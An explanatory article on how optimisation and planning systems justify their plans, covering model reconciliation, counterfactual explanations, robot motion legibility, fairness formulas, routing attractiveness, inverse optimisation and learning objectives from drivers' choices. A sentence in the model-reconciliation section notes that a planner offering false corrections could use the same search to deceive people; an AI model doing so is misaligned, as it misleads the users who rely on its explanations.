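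However, the shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. In the paper's example, a robot called Fetch may topple if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room, and "it has to tuck its arm before moving" answers the question. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be low, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. A more robust explanation is that the torso must be low and that tucking the arm lowers it. No further correction to the person's understanding of the robot would then make the plan look wrong.

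Chakraborti and colleagues tested their algorithms on three standard planning problems. They created the "human" model by deleting parts of the robot's model. In two of the problems, one to three corrections out of ten were enough. In the third, the listener needed four or all five corrections. When the models had ten differences, the hardest searches took nearly two hours.

The method assumes that the system knows the listener's picture of the situation and that the listener, once corrected, can work out the best plan as well as the computer can. The second assumption is doubtful for anything much larger than a choice between two streets, given the limits of human reasoning. There may also be several equally short explanations, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent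 in theory. More worryingly, as Chakraborti and colleagues themselves point out, a planner free to offer false corrections could use the same kind of search to deceive people.

Instead of explaining an unexpected plan, a system can choose the one people expect, even if it is less efficient. Researchers call such a plan *explicable*. In the bus example, the explicable plan is to take the direct street and lose a minute, which may be less trouble than telling every passenger about the roadworks. But the expected plan has to work. Fetch might fall over if it set off with its arm out, as its owner expected.

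### Answering "why not us?"

People who lose out from a plan often want to know what would have to be different for them to get the result they want. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) look for the smallest change in the data that would produce that result.

If the planner of the clinic road minimises total travel, the ten people at kilometre 30 could learn that their end would tie for the best site with 80 more neighbours and be the only best site with 81 more. The paper calls the first answer a *weak* explanation and the second a *strong* one. The difference matters because the software may still choose the other site when there is a tie. In a *relative* explanation, the favoured plan need not be optimal, as long as its total travel stays within a set multiple of the current total.

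One of the paper's examples shows how these answers can mislead. A buyer needs set amounts of energy, protein and fat at the lowest cost, and two suppliers sell beans, rice and wheat. The cheapest choice is 1,750 grams of wheat from Supplier 1, at a cost of 5,250. Supplier 2 asks for the smallest price changes that would let her sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. For the relative explanation, the total cost must not rise.

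| Type of explanation | Change in Supplier 2's prices (per 100 g) | What the software then buys |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Wheat from 500 to 29.1 | 1,750 g of wheat from Supplier 2 |
| Weak | Beans from 1,434 to 150, rice from 1,336 to 75 | 1,750 g of wheat from Supplier 1 |
| Strong | None found within two hours | – |

With either set of price cuts, the supplier still sells no beans or rice. The weak explanation only creates a tie, which the software happens to break in favour of Supplier 1. Under the relative explanation, the buyer could take the supplier's beans and rice without paying more than before, but would pay far less by taking only her wheat. Both explanations are correct under their definitions, but a supplier who acted on either without understanding its definition would be disappointed.

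Computing time is another obstacle. In a fuller version of the food problem, relative explanations took milliseconds and weak ones took up to a minute, while many strong ones could not be confirmed. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to whole-number and yes-or-no choices, such as whether a region gets a relief depot. They prove that even deciding whether an explanation exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the planning itself. Their methods found the best explanations for small problems of up to 40 items within a few hours.

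Kurtz and colleagues also recommend telling people how much worse the total would be under the option they wanted. On the clinic road, building at kilometre 30 would raise total travel from 300 to 2,700 person-km. The ten wouldn't learn from this comparison what would change the decision, but anyone can check it.

### Two ways for a plan to seem unnatural

Research on robots helps explain what people may mean when they object to a plan because it looks odd. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two easily confused properties. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to handwriting. Friends who opened your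 diary would expect your everyday scrawl, not the careful handwriting you use when others have to read it.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that start out equally far away, and an observer assumes that it prefers short paths. In a simplified version of the researchers' formula, each extra unit of length makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Partway along a straight reach, the right cup is 6 units away and the left one 6.5, so the observer gives the right cup only a 62% probability. If the hand swings out to the right first, the distances at a similar stage might be 6.9 and 8.4, which raises the probability to 82%. The curved path is less predictable and about 11% longer, but more legible.

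Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. In further studies with novice users, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal clearer only up to a point. Beyond that, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

In this theory, predictability depends on the cost that the observer *thinks* the robot is minimising. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the lowest-cost path as the most predictable one, which is right only if the observer and the robot have the same costs and know about the same obstacles. Otherwise, a robot can minimise its own cost and still move in a way that looks unnatural.

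The distinction also applies to plans. A timetable with buses at 7:52, 8:07 and 8:31 is illegible to passengers who can't tell what it is for. A note saying that the buses meet trains would fix that. Passengers who already know the purpose may still find the times unpredictable, because they don't know when the trains arrive or because they assumed the planner wanted times that are easy to remember. A robot can at least bend its path to signal its goal, but *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot give way or ask for clarification when movement can't resolve the ambiguity.

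### When everybody has the facts

In the original clinic example, all 100 people could know where everyone lives and how far each would travel under every plan. The ten at kilometre 30 could still object to a clinic at kilometre 0 without being mistaken about any of these facts.

Model reconciliation can also cover aims. Chakraborti and colleagues list goals and the costs of actions among the things an explanation can correct, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences could count as part of the model. But a cost in a model may record either a fact or a judgement. If the model says a detour takes 14 minutes, that is a fact, and a passenger who thought otherwise was mistaken. The model might also count a minute of walking the same as a minute on the bus, but this is a judgement that a passenger with bad knees could reject without being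 misinformed. An algorithm that searches for the smallest set of corrections can't distinguish facts from judgements unless somebody has labelled them.

Kurtz and colleagues describe a dispute over both information and values. In December 2006 Netherlands Railways introduced a timetable built with optimisation software. Employees called early versions of their schedules "boring" because each person's work was much the same every day. They knew what the schedules contained. The planners had not accounted for the staff's dislike of monotony, but learning about it did not settle how much efficiency to give up for variety. The staff accepted the schedules after the railway took their complaints into account and explained the result better, so the case doesn't show which mattered more.

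In the expectation framework, also, only one person sets the objective. If people at both ends of the clinic road expect a trip of at most 10 km, no site satisfies everyone, and asking them about the facts won't change that. Mechergui and Sreedharan do not address whether a user's wishes fit the values of the wider society, which they regard as a separate problem.

Planners can get some idea of why people object by giving them the missing facts and asking again. If passengers drop their complaint after hearing about the roadworks, they probably lacked information. Those who still object may distrust the figures, or they may want the planner to minimise something else.

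## The case for writing fairness and other values into the formula

People who still object to a plan once they have the facts may care about something the designers left out of the formula. For example, a bus company that minimises fuel use may hear that elderly passengers can't manage the walk to the new stops. On this view, the passengers are right to object, and the company should add walking distance to its model and run the software again.

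### Values already in the model

Designers may resist such additions because they want to keep the calculation objective. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that value judgements enter at every stage of building a model. Whoever writes the objective function decides which goals count and how much each matters. Whoever picks the decision variables (the quantities the software may change) makes an assumption about who controls them. Letting a staffing model move workers' hours freely, for instance, means assuming that the employer may do so. Constraints can express a moral standard as well as a physical limit. The data also reflects a choice. If a transit model describes a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level, nothing about the driver or the seats can affect the plan.

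Leaving a value out of the formula is also a choice, though not always a conscious one. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that uses software to minimise the cost of its cloth. The software recommends a new factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or it may have left them out of the formula on purpose. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from reading it whether the omission was careless or intentional.

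This argument puts some of the burden of proof on the designer. A designer who leaves long walks out of the formula because any weight would be arbitrary has given them a weight of zero, and has to defend that number too. But the argument doesn't show that a particular objection is about values. The bus passengers could be objecting because they are wrong about how far away the new stops are.

### Weights, limits and priorities

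A designer can add a value to a model as a weighted term in the objective function, as a hard constraint, or as part of a strict order of priorities. These methods can give different results when aims conflict. Suppose the designer of the clinic road (90 people at kilometre 0, ten at kilometre 30) wants to keep total travel low but also avoid very long trips.

With a weighted term, the software minimises total travel plus *w* times the longest trip, where the designer chooses *w*. If the clinic is at kilometre *x*, between 0 and 15, total travel is 300 + 80*x* and the longest trip is 30 − *x*. Each kilometre towards the ten therefore adds 80 to total travel and takes *w* off the weighted term. The clinic stays at kilometre 0 if *w* is below 80 and moves to kilometre 15 if *w* is above 80. At exactly 80, every site from kilometre 0 to kilometre 15 ties. A designer who changes the weight from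 79 to 81 moves the clinic 15 km, and no weight makes kilometre 10 the only best site. The jump happens because total travel and the longest trip both change at a steady rate as the clinic moves. Squared distances change at a varying rate, which is why they gave a compromise site at kilometre 3.

A hard constraint can produce the compromise that the weight couldn't. The 20 km limit, for example, puts the clinic at kilometre 10, as far from the ten as the limit allows. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints in this way. A constraint adds no credit for doing better than the limit. Similarly, a property developer who must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, and otherwise maximises profit, will probably build only that number.

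A limit also implies a trade-off, even if the designer never states it. Tightening the limit from 20 km to 19 would add 80 person-km of travel. By stopping at 20, the designer has decided that cutting one more kilometre isn't worth 80 person-km, although cutting the previous one was. Such a sharp cut-off is hard to defend for a trip to a clinic, but it makes more sense for a rule that people don't want to trade off at all, such as a legal maximum on a driver's hours.

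Under a strict order of priorities, the software finds the best plans for the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. The clinic road has no ties, so the lower-ranked aim has no effect. A strict order works better when many plans tie. A school district that minimises the number of buses may find thousands of plans that use 40, and can then choose the one with the shortest rides. But under a strict order, the district would have to reject a plan with 41 buses even if that plan halved every ride. Designers can soften the order by accepting plans that come close to the best result on the main aim. On the clinic road, allowing total travel to rise by 10% would move the clinic 375 metres.

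| How the designer adds the longest trip | Clinic at | Longest trip | Total travel (person-km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 80 | km 0 | 30 km | 300 |
| Weight above 80 | km 15 | 15 km | 1,500 |
| Limit of 20 km | km 10 | 20 km | 1,100 |
| Total travel has priority | km 0 | 30 km | 300 |
| Longest trip has priority | km 15 | 15 km | 1,500 |

It also matters which value is the objective and which is the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways of running a city's transport. A private contractor might maximise profit while meeting a required level of service in poor neighbourhoods. A public agency might maximise access while staying within a budget. Both models include access and money, but the contractor has no reason to exceed the required service, while the agency has reason to spend its full budget on improving access.

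### Sharing an hour of machine time

Economists and engineers have worked out formulas for fairness. Suppose two people share a machine for an hour. The fast user makes 10 units an hour and the slow user makes 1. If the fast user gets a fraction *x* of the hour, they make 10*x* units and the slow user makes 1 − *x*.

The total is 10*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 9*x*, which is largest when *x* = 1. The fast user then makes 10 units and the slow user makes none.

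*Maximin*, a principle that the philosopher John Rawls popularised, makes the worst-off person's result as good as possible. Here that means equal outputs, since otherwise the planner could raise the lower output by giving that user more time. Setting 10*x* = 1 − *x* gives *x* = 1/11, so each user makes about 0.91 units.

*Proportional fairness* maximises the sum of the logarithms of what people get. Here the sum is log(10*x*) + log(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 1/2, so the fast user makes 5 units and the slow user makes 0.5. No change from a proportionally fair split can produce total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses. For example, giving the fast user six more minutes would raise their output by 20% and cut the slow user's by 20%.

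All three rules belong to a family called *α-fairness*, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) study in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*. The planner picks a number α of zero or more and maximises the sum of *u*¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α) over everyone, where *u* is what a person gets. At α = 1, where that expression would divide by zero, log *u* replaces it. The number α measures aversion to inequality, because a small extra amount for someone who already has *u* counts in proportion to 1/*u*ᵅ. At α = 0, the extra amount counts the same for everybody. At α = 1, it counts twice as much for a person who has half as much as someone else, and at α = 2, four times as much.

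If the best split gives both users some time, an extra second must be worth the same with either user, or the planner could improve the split by moving time between them. The fast user produces ten times as much per second, so the fast user's output *F* and the slow user's output *S* must satisfy 10/*F*ᵅ = 1/*S*ᵅ, or (*F*/*S*)ᵅ = 10. At α = 2, *F*/*S* is the square root of 10, about 3.16. If *x* is the fast user's share of the time, then 10*x* = 3.16(1 − *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 0.24 and outputs of about 2.40 and 0.76 units. As α grows, *F*/*S* approaches 1, which is the maximin result.

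| Rule | α | Fast user's time | Fast user makes | Slow user makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 60 min | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | 1 | 30 min | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| α-fairness | 2 | 14.4 min | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| Maximin | the limit as α grows | 5.5 min | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

Maximin can look strange here. If the slow user made only 0.1 units an hour, maximin would leave the fast user about 36 seconds, and each would make roughly 0.1 units. Maximin gives more of the hour to whoever is worse at using the machine. Few people would run a workshop that way, but it may be right for pain relief, where a patient who responds poorly to treatment may need more of it.

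The results also depend on what the units measure. Suppose each of the slow user's units does as much good as ten of the fast user's. Maximin would give each user half an hour if it were applied to the good done instead of the number of units. Proportional fairness would give each user half an hour under either measure, because multiplying one person's benefit by ten only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms. So except under proportional fairness, somebody has to decide how to compare people's benefits before a value of α has a clear meaning.

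### What people choose for others

Most optimisers would already match people's sense of what ought to happen if people who allocate things for others usually chose the largest total. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) tested whether they do in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*. They recruited 173 people in the United States online and asked each to choose, 20 times, which one drink a hotel should serve to two guests. A table showed how many points of enjoyment each guest would get from each of four drinks.

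In the researchers' example, the four drinks differ as follows:

| Drink | One guest | Other guest | Total | Best if the aim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 7 | the smallest gap |
| B | 5 | 8 | 13 | the best result for the worse-off guest (maximin) |
| C | 4 | 11 | 15 | the largest total |
| D | 2 | 12 | 14 | the happiest single guest |

The team fitted a statistical model to find which aim best described each participant's choices. Among people who played the hotel manager, the best match was maximin for 83% and the largest total for only 3%. When a robot was the manager, maximin was still the most common match, at 63% to 83% depending on whether the guests were friends, strangers or neither.

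Maximin did less well when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, the kind of ignorance Rawls recommended for reaching fair principles. It best matched the choices of only 48% of them, compared with 27% for making a single guest as happy as possible and 18% for the largest total. Some participants seemed to treat the choice as a gamble, and one explained that "one of us might as well be very happy". The drop may be partly chance, because this condition had only 33 participants and an overall test found no significant difference between the conditions.

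In a second experiment, 24 people chose two drinks in a row for the same guests. When Gates and colleagues added up each guest's enjoyment over both rounds, maximin best described the choices of 87% of participants. Participants followed it less closely within each round. If people judge schedules this way, a formula that scores each schedule separately will miss part of what they want. A nurse, for example, may accept a bad roster this month if next month's makes up for it.

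These results support the view that a formula for the total leaves out something people care about. But with only two guests, participants never had to decide whether to inconvenience ninety people for the sake of ten. They also had nothing at stake, and neither guest was needier or more deserving. Gates and colleagues mention a 1987 experiment by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, in which people chose among rules for distributing income across a whole society. They preferred the rule that maximized average income while guaranteeing a minimum, which amounts to maximizing the total under a hard constraint.

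### Routes that look wrong

People also object to plans that treat everyone fairly but look odd. *Visual Attractiveness in Routing Problems* (Rossit, Vigo and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on delivery routes that look acceptable to planners and drivers. It traces the term "visual attractiveness" to customers of the routing-software company ORTEC, some of whom thought the company's plans were poor for reasons unrelated to cost or distance.

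Some of those reasons were probably mistakes. Drivers whose routes overlap tend to assume the planning was inefficient. Planners dislike having a van bound for a distant town serve customers near the depot on the way, because they think of the long drive as expensive and want to fill the van with distant orders. They would rather send a second van to the nearby customers, even if that costs slightly more. People can reliably judge a good route by eye in simple cases. When researchers asked one group to draw the shortest loop through a set of points and another to draw the most attractive one, the lengths hardly differed. But Rossit and colleagues conclude that this skill declines as problems get more complex, and time windows and vehicle capacities add to the complexity.

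Other reasons were practical benefits missing from the formula. A driver who stays in one area gets to know its streets and customers, can find a way around a traffic jam, and can easily go back to someone who wasn't ready. Neighbours who subscribe to the same newspaper get it at about the same time.

To put these preferences into a formula, researchers measure three features:

- Compactness is how close together a route's stops are. A common measure is the average distance from each stop to the centre of the route.
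- Crossing is how much different routes get in each other's way. Software can count the places where they cross, usually ignoring the area around the depot, where crossings are hard to avoid. It can also draw the tightest outline around each route's stops, like a rubber band around pins, and count the stops that fall inside more than one outline.
- Complexity is how tangled a single route is. One measure adds up the angles through which the vehicle turns. Another looks at where a route crosses itself. If a crossing splits a 13 km loop into parts of 10 km and 3 km, the score is 3/13, or 23%.

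Improving these scores usually makes routes longer, but estimates of how much vary widely. In *Visual attractiveness in vehicle routing via bi-objective optimization*, Rocha, Aloise and colleagues (2022) used software to search for plans that were both low-cost and compact. The average increase in cost was at most 4% in each of four groups of standard test problems. In one problem with four vehicles, a plan that cost 1.7% more reduced the spread of the routes by 46%. On the real street network of Washington, D.C., with randomly placed customers, two of the more compact plans shown in the paper took 2.8% and 2.1% more travel time than the fastest plan.

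The loss of efficiency was much greater in *Optimisation of Residential Waste Collection*, a master's thesis by van der Helm (2026) on 12 real waste-collection routes in New Zealand and the United States. The trucks can pick up bins on only one side, so they have to drive every street twice, and on the fastest route a truck may return for the opposite kerb much later. Van der Helm used a weighted sum of travel time and four measures of attractiveness. Because minutes and crossings have no common unit, she divided each measure by its value on the fastest route before adding them. The new routes returned to the same neighbourhood a median of 90% less often and crossed themselves 48% less, but they took a median of 40.5% longer.

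That figure covers only the driving between the streets where the truck collects. Collection takes the same time on every route, so the working day would lengthen by less than 40%. The weights also strongly favoured tidy routes, whereas many of the plans in Rocha and colleagues' averages were close to the cheapest. The extra driving therefore depends on how attractive the routes have to be. Attractiveness also has several measures, which don't always improve together. In the waste-collection study, the jumps between one street and the next got longer, by a median of 19%, while the other three measures improved.

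In a few cases, more attractive routes were also cheaper. At the Dutch shop chain Zeeman, experienced planners could improve the software's routes by hand, and adding rules about attractiveness then cut costs. An extra rule can't improve on a true optimum, so the software must have been failing to find the cheapest routes. The planners were right to find the routes suspicious, but the problem was this failure rather than a value missing from the formula.

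A case at Coca-Cola also suggests that objections don't always reveal missing values. The company's routing software adds a penalty for spread-out routes. Dispatchers set it high at first, which produces routes much like the ones they used to draw themselves. As they and the drivers get used to the new routes, they lower the penalty and costs fall. Rossit and colleagues describe this as a smoother way to introduce better routes, and it probably is. But if staff stop minding spread-out routes once they know them, the penalty was partly making up for unfamiliarity. An elderly passenger's difficulty with a long walk won't fade with familiarity. Designers could roughly test which kind of objection they face by gradually lowering a weight and seeing whether the complaints return.

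### Who sets the weights?

A designer who agrees to include fairness still has to choose a version of it. Each of the four aims in the drinks example leads to a different drink, and the fair splits of the machine hour give the fast user anywhere from 5.5 minutes to 30 or more. Critics can reasonably say that with the formula, people just argue about the number α instead of the plan.

That number is also easy to abuse. Suppose a manager has already decided to give the fast user 40 minutes. The users would make 6.67 and 0.33 units, a ratio of 20 to 1, and setting α to about 0.77 makes this split optimal. The manager could then present a private preference as the result of a fairness formula. Laufer and colleagues make the general point that anyone can present any decision as the optimum of some problem.

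Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing one α as a long-term policy and applying it to every case. They discuss how the US Federal Aviation Administration reassigns landing slots in bad weather. Minimising total delay costs could put most of the burden on one airline. If officials picked a new α for every storm, each airline could press for the value that helped it that day. With a fixed α, an airline may lose in one storm and gain in the next. To choose α, officials can compare how much total benefit is lost and how well the worst-off party does at different values.

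Fixing α in advance makes it harder to rig individual decisions, but it doesn't show that the chosen value is right. It also works less well when the same people lose every time. An airline faces many storms, so the delays can fall on different passengers, but when a village gets only one clinic, the residents who live farthest away are at a disadvantage on every visit. Some researchers would instead estimate the weights from people's answers to simple comparisons.

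The criteria don't always disagree. Drink A gives one guest 3 points and the other 4, while drink B gives them 5 and 8, so both guests are better off with B. Every value of α ranks B above A, and only someone who valued equality for its own sake would choose A. A formula can rule out plans like A and leave people to debate the rest.

### When the measure misses the value

Software can account for a value only through something it can measure, and that measure may represent the value poorly. Laufer and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined a type of algorithm that helps allocate health services for about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their future health costs instead. Because Black patients historically had less access to care, their costs understated their needs,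 and the algorithm recommended extra help for too few of them.

Rocha and colleagues found a similar problem with routes. One of their measures of compactness was the greatest distance between any two stops on the same route. In one test problem, the software reduced this distance from 70 to 63, but the cost rose by 12% and the routes crossed one another in several places. Using this measure increased the average number of crossings in all four groups of test problems. The measure depends only on the two stops farthest apart, so the software can put next-door neighbours on different routes without affecting the score.

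Optimisation tends to make such gaps worse. Software that searches millions of plans for the best score will find good plans, but also plans that score well only because the measure is incomplete. A measure that works well for judging hand-drawn routes may therefore become unreliable when software optimises for it. Pursuing a good measure too far can be just as bad. Laufer and colleagues point out that a car company that cared only about safety would build cars that never moved.

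Designers can reply that these are reasons to improve the measure rather than leave the value out. When Rocha and colleagues replaced the greatest distance with the sum of squared distances to each route's centre, the average number of crossings fell in three of the four groups. They could compare the two because they checked the routes against measures that weren't in the formula. Planners can do the same, and complaints about a trial plan will sometimes point to a problem that none of the measures captured.

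This reply works for values that describe the plan itself, such as distance, waiting time or how evenly the burdens fall. But villagers who wanted a say in choosing the clinic's site object to how the planner decided, and moving the clinic won't satisfy them.

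## The case for learning what people value from their choices

A designer who wants to add convenience or fairness to a formula has to know which considerations matter and how much weight each deserves, but people often can't say. A delivery driver may avoid a street for years without thinking of it as a rule, and so may not mention it when a dispatcher asks for their preferences. But the driver shows what matters with every choice of route. A computer may be able to find a formula that explains a record of those choices and use it to plan new routes.

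On this view, people provide useful data when they override the system's recommendation. If a driver leaves the computed route, someone who wants to learn from choices would record the detour and ask what the formula is missing, while someone who thinks people misjudge good plans would train the driver to stay on the route.

### Working backwards from a choice

Ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and looks for the best decision. Inverse optimisation, as Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimization*, starts with decisions that somebody has made and looks for an objective, constraints or both that would make those decisions optimal or close to it.

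Suppose a driver cares about distance and about difficult turns, such as a turn across a busy road. Each route's score is its length in kilometres plus an unknown amount *t* for each difficult turn, and we assume the driver picks the route with the lower score. On Monday the driver takes a 6 km route with no difficult turns over a 5 km route with two. Then 6 ≤ 5 + 2*t*, so *t* is at least 0.5. On Tuesday the driver takes a 4 km route with one difficult turn over a 5 km route with none. Then 4 + *t* ≤ 5, so *t* is at most 1. For this driver, a difficult turn is as bad as between 500 metres and a kilometre of extra driving, a figure the driver might never have come up with if asked.

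Two choices are enough to predict some others. The driver should prefer 9 km with no difficult turns to 8 km with four, because avoiding four turns is worth at least 2 km of extra driving. But a choice between 10 km with none and 8.5 km with two could go either way, depending on whether *t* is above 0.75. This is a good question to ask because either answer would halve the range of possible values for *t*.

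Real drivers are less consistent. Suppose that on Wednesday the driver chooses 7 km with no difficult turns over 5 km with one. This implies that *t* is at least 2, which contradicts Tuesday's choice. Software can then look for the value that comes closest to explaining all three days, for example by minimising the total amount by which the chosen routes are longer than the alternatives, counting each difficult turn as *t* km. Every value of *t* from 1 to 2 does equally well, with a total excess of 1 km. So one odd choice, perhaps made because of a traffic jam that nobody recorded, has raised the estimate and doubled the width of the range.

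The method therefore depends on the strong assumption that the expert is minimising a cost the researcher doesn't know, under constraints the researcher does know (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*). If the shorter road was closed on Wednesday and the researcher didn't know, the software would wrongly attribute the detour to a dislike of turns.

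A delivery route with 150 stops has far more than one unknown. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues let the software learn a separate cost for each possible leg. It computes the best route under its current estimates and compares it with the one the driver took. Then it lowers the cost of legs that only the driver used and raises the cost of legs that only the computed route used. If every leg cost nothing, all routes would tie and the driver's would count as optimal. To rule out this trivial solution, the researchers give alternative routes a discount for every leg on which they differ from the driver's, so the driver's route has to beat them by a margin.

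### Learning from comparisons

Choices made on the road come with whatever alternatives were available that day. Researchers can also show people two options and ask which they prefer. A common way to learn from the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the better one. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are costs, so that lower is better, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

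1 / (1 + e^(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

When the costs are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A costs one unit less than B and to 95% if A costs three units less. People can make mistakes under this model, but they make fewer when one option is much better.

With one kilometre as the unit of cost and *t* at 0.75, the model gives the driver's Monday choice a probability of 62% and the Tuesday choice 56%, so the probability of both is 35%. If *t* is 0.25 or 2, it is only 26%. The computer looks for the value of *t* that makes the recorded choices most probable, which here is about 1.04, slightly above the upper limit of 1 from the earlier argument. The model allows for some randomness in every choice, so two choices can't rule out any value completely.

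A reward model is a scoring formula learned from people's judgements. A planner can use one as its objective function if the model scores each option separately. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, point out that the more obvious approach is to give the software both options together and have it predict which one people would prefer. That would work for comparing pairs, but it would give a planner no score to minimise.

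The group, which includes the control engineer Alberto Bemporad, used learned scores in model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Engineers often struggle to write the controller's objective because they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

Krupa and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated row of three objects joined by springs. The controller had to bring them to rest by pushing the outer two. They replaced the human judge with a hidden formula that selected whichever of two motions had the lower cost.

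| Comparisons used for training | Correct predictions on 500 test pairs | Extra cost compared with a controller that had the hidden formula |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 83% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 36% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 11% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1% |

The learned objective eventually worked almost as well as the hidden one. But a formula that predicts most comparisons correctly can still be a poor objective. Random weights predicted 83% of the comparisons correctly, presumably because many pairs contained one clearly worse motion, but they produced poor controllers. Going from 60 to 100 comparisons slightly improved the predictions but made the control worse. The smaller figures also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers trained 20 versions for each row and kept the one that did best on the 500 test pairs.

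The learned weights often looked quite different from the hidden ones, even when the controller performed well. This is no problem for an engineer who only wants the objects to settle, but it matters more to someone who hopes to infer a person's values from the weights.

A person would soon tire of answering hundreds of questions. A follow-up paper, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), describes software that chooses which pairs to ask about. It looks for pairs where the current model can't confidently predict the answer, like the choice between 10 km and 8.5 km with two turns. Choices between nearly identical motions are always hard to predict, but the answers provide very little information. The software therefore also favours pairs in which the two motions differ from each other and from those in earlier questions.

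After 20 random comparisons and 20 chosen ones, the new controller was about as good as one trained on 300. The artificial judge preferred it from 101 of 200 starting positions. A real judge would have to answer somewhat more than 40 questions, because in each round the researchers trained two versions and used the hidden criterion to pick the better one, a choice the judge would have to make instead. Neither paper tested the method on people, who get bored and contradict themselves.

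### The Amazon challenge

A much larger experiment used the choices of real delivery drivers. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. A typical route had almost 150 stops. Entrants could study 6,112 of the routes, including the actual order of the stops, and Amazon kept the other 3,072 for judging.

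Amazon also graded each route as high, medium or low in quality, based on factors such as customer satisfaction and productivity. It used only high-quality routes in the judging set, so the aim was to learn from good drivers rather than from all drivers.

The drivers started out with computed routes but often left them. According to MIT News, in *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, they knew which roads were hard to navigate in heavy traffic, where they could park and which stops they could conveniently serve together. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, add that drivers like to repeat routes they know.

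In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), who won the competition, compared 1,107 high-quality routes driven with the fastest possible ones. Every delivery on the driven routes had succeeded at the first attempt. Their travel time averaged 204 minutes, 12.9% longer than the 181 minutes for the fastest routes. The organisers took the drivers' deviations as a sign that the formula was incomplete, rather than that the drivers were wasting time.

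Entrants got a score for how much their proposed order of stops differed from the driver's, with 0 for a perfect match. The score was the product of two numbers. The first measured jumps in the order. If the driver visited A, B, C, D, E and the entry proposed A, B, D, C, E, the entry jumped over one position between B and D and another between C and E. Dividing those two skipped positions by the ten possible pairs of stops gives 0.2. The second number was the average travel time, suitably scaled, of the changes needed to turn one order into the other. Swapping two neighbours' houses therefore raised the score less than swapping two stops on opposite sides of town.

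Individual addresses rarely appeared on more than one route, so they revealed little about drivers' choices. But Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, which did appear repeatedly. A route passed through about 20 zones, with around seven stops in each, and drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. The main difficulty was predicting the order of the zones.

For each new route, Cook and colleagues looked for a past route from the same depot that shared as many zones with it as possible, favouring higher-quality routes. They then had the software visit the shared zones in roughly the same order. They also noticed a pattern in the zone labels. A driver might visit A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then come back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The team turned these patterns into constraints, with penalties for breaking them, and used a conventional route optimiser to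 find a short route that mostly obeyed them.

| What determined the order of stops | Score on the 1,107 routes |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| The same, but finishing each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, plus zone order from a similar past route | 0.033 |
| The same, plus patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| The driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

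Other teams learned the zone order differently. Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services estimated the probability of each possible next zone from the zones just visited, much as a phone suggests the next word. Their score on the judging routes was 0.0374. Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues in Amsterdam counted how often drivers had gone from one zone to another and balanced those counts against distance. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021), their paper, reports that past routes were most useful for predicting where a driver would start. Towards the end of a route, ignoring past routes and assuming that the driver wanted to get back to the depot quickly worked best.

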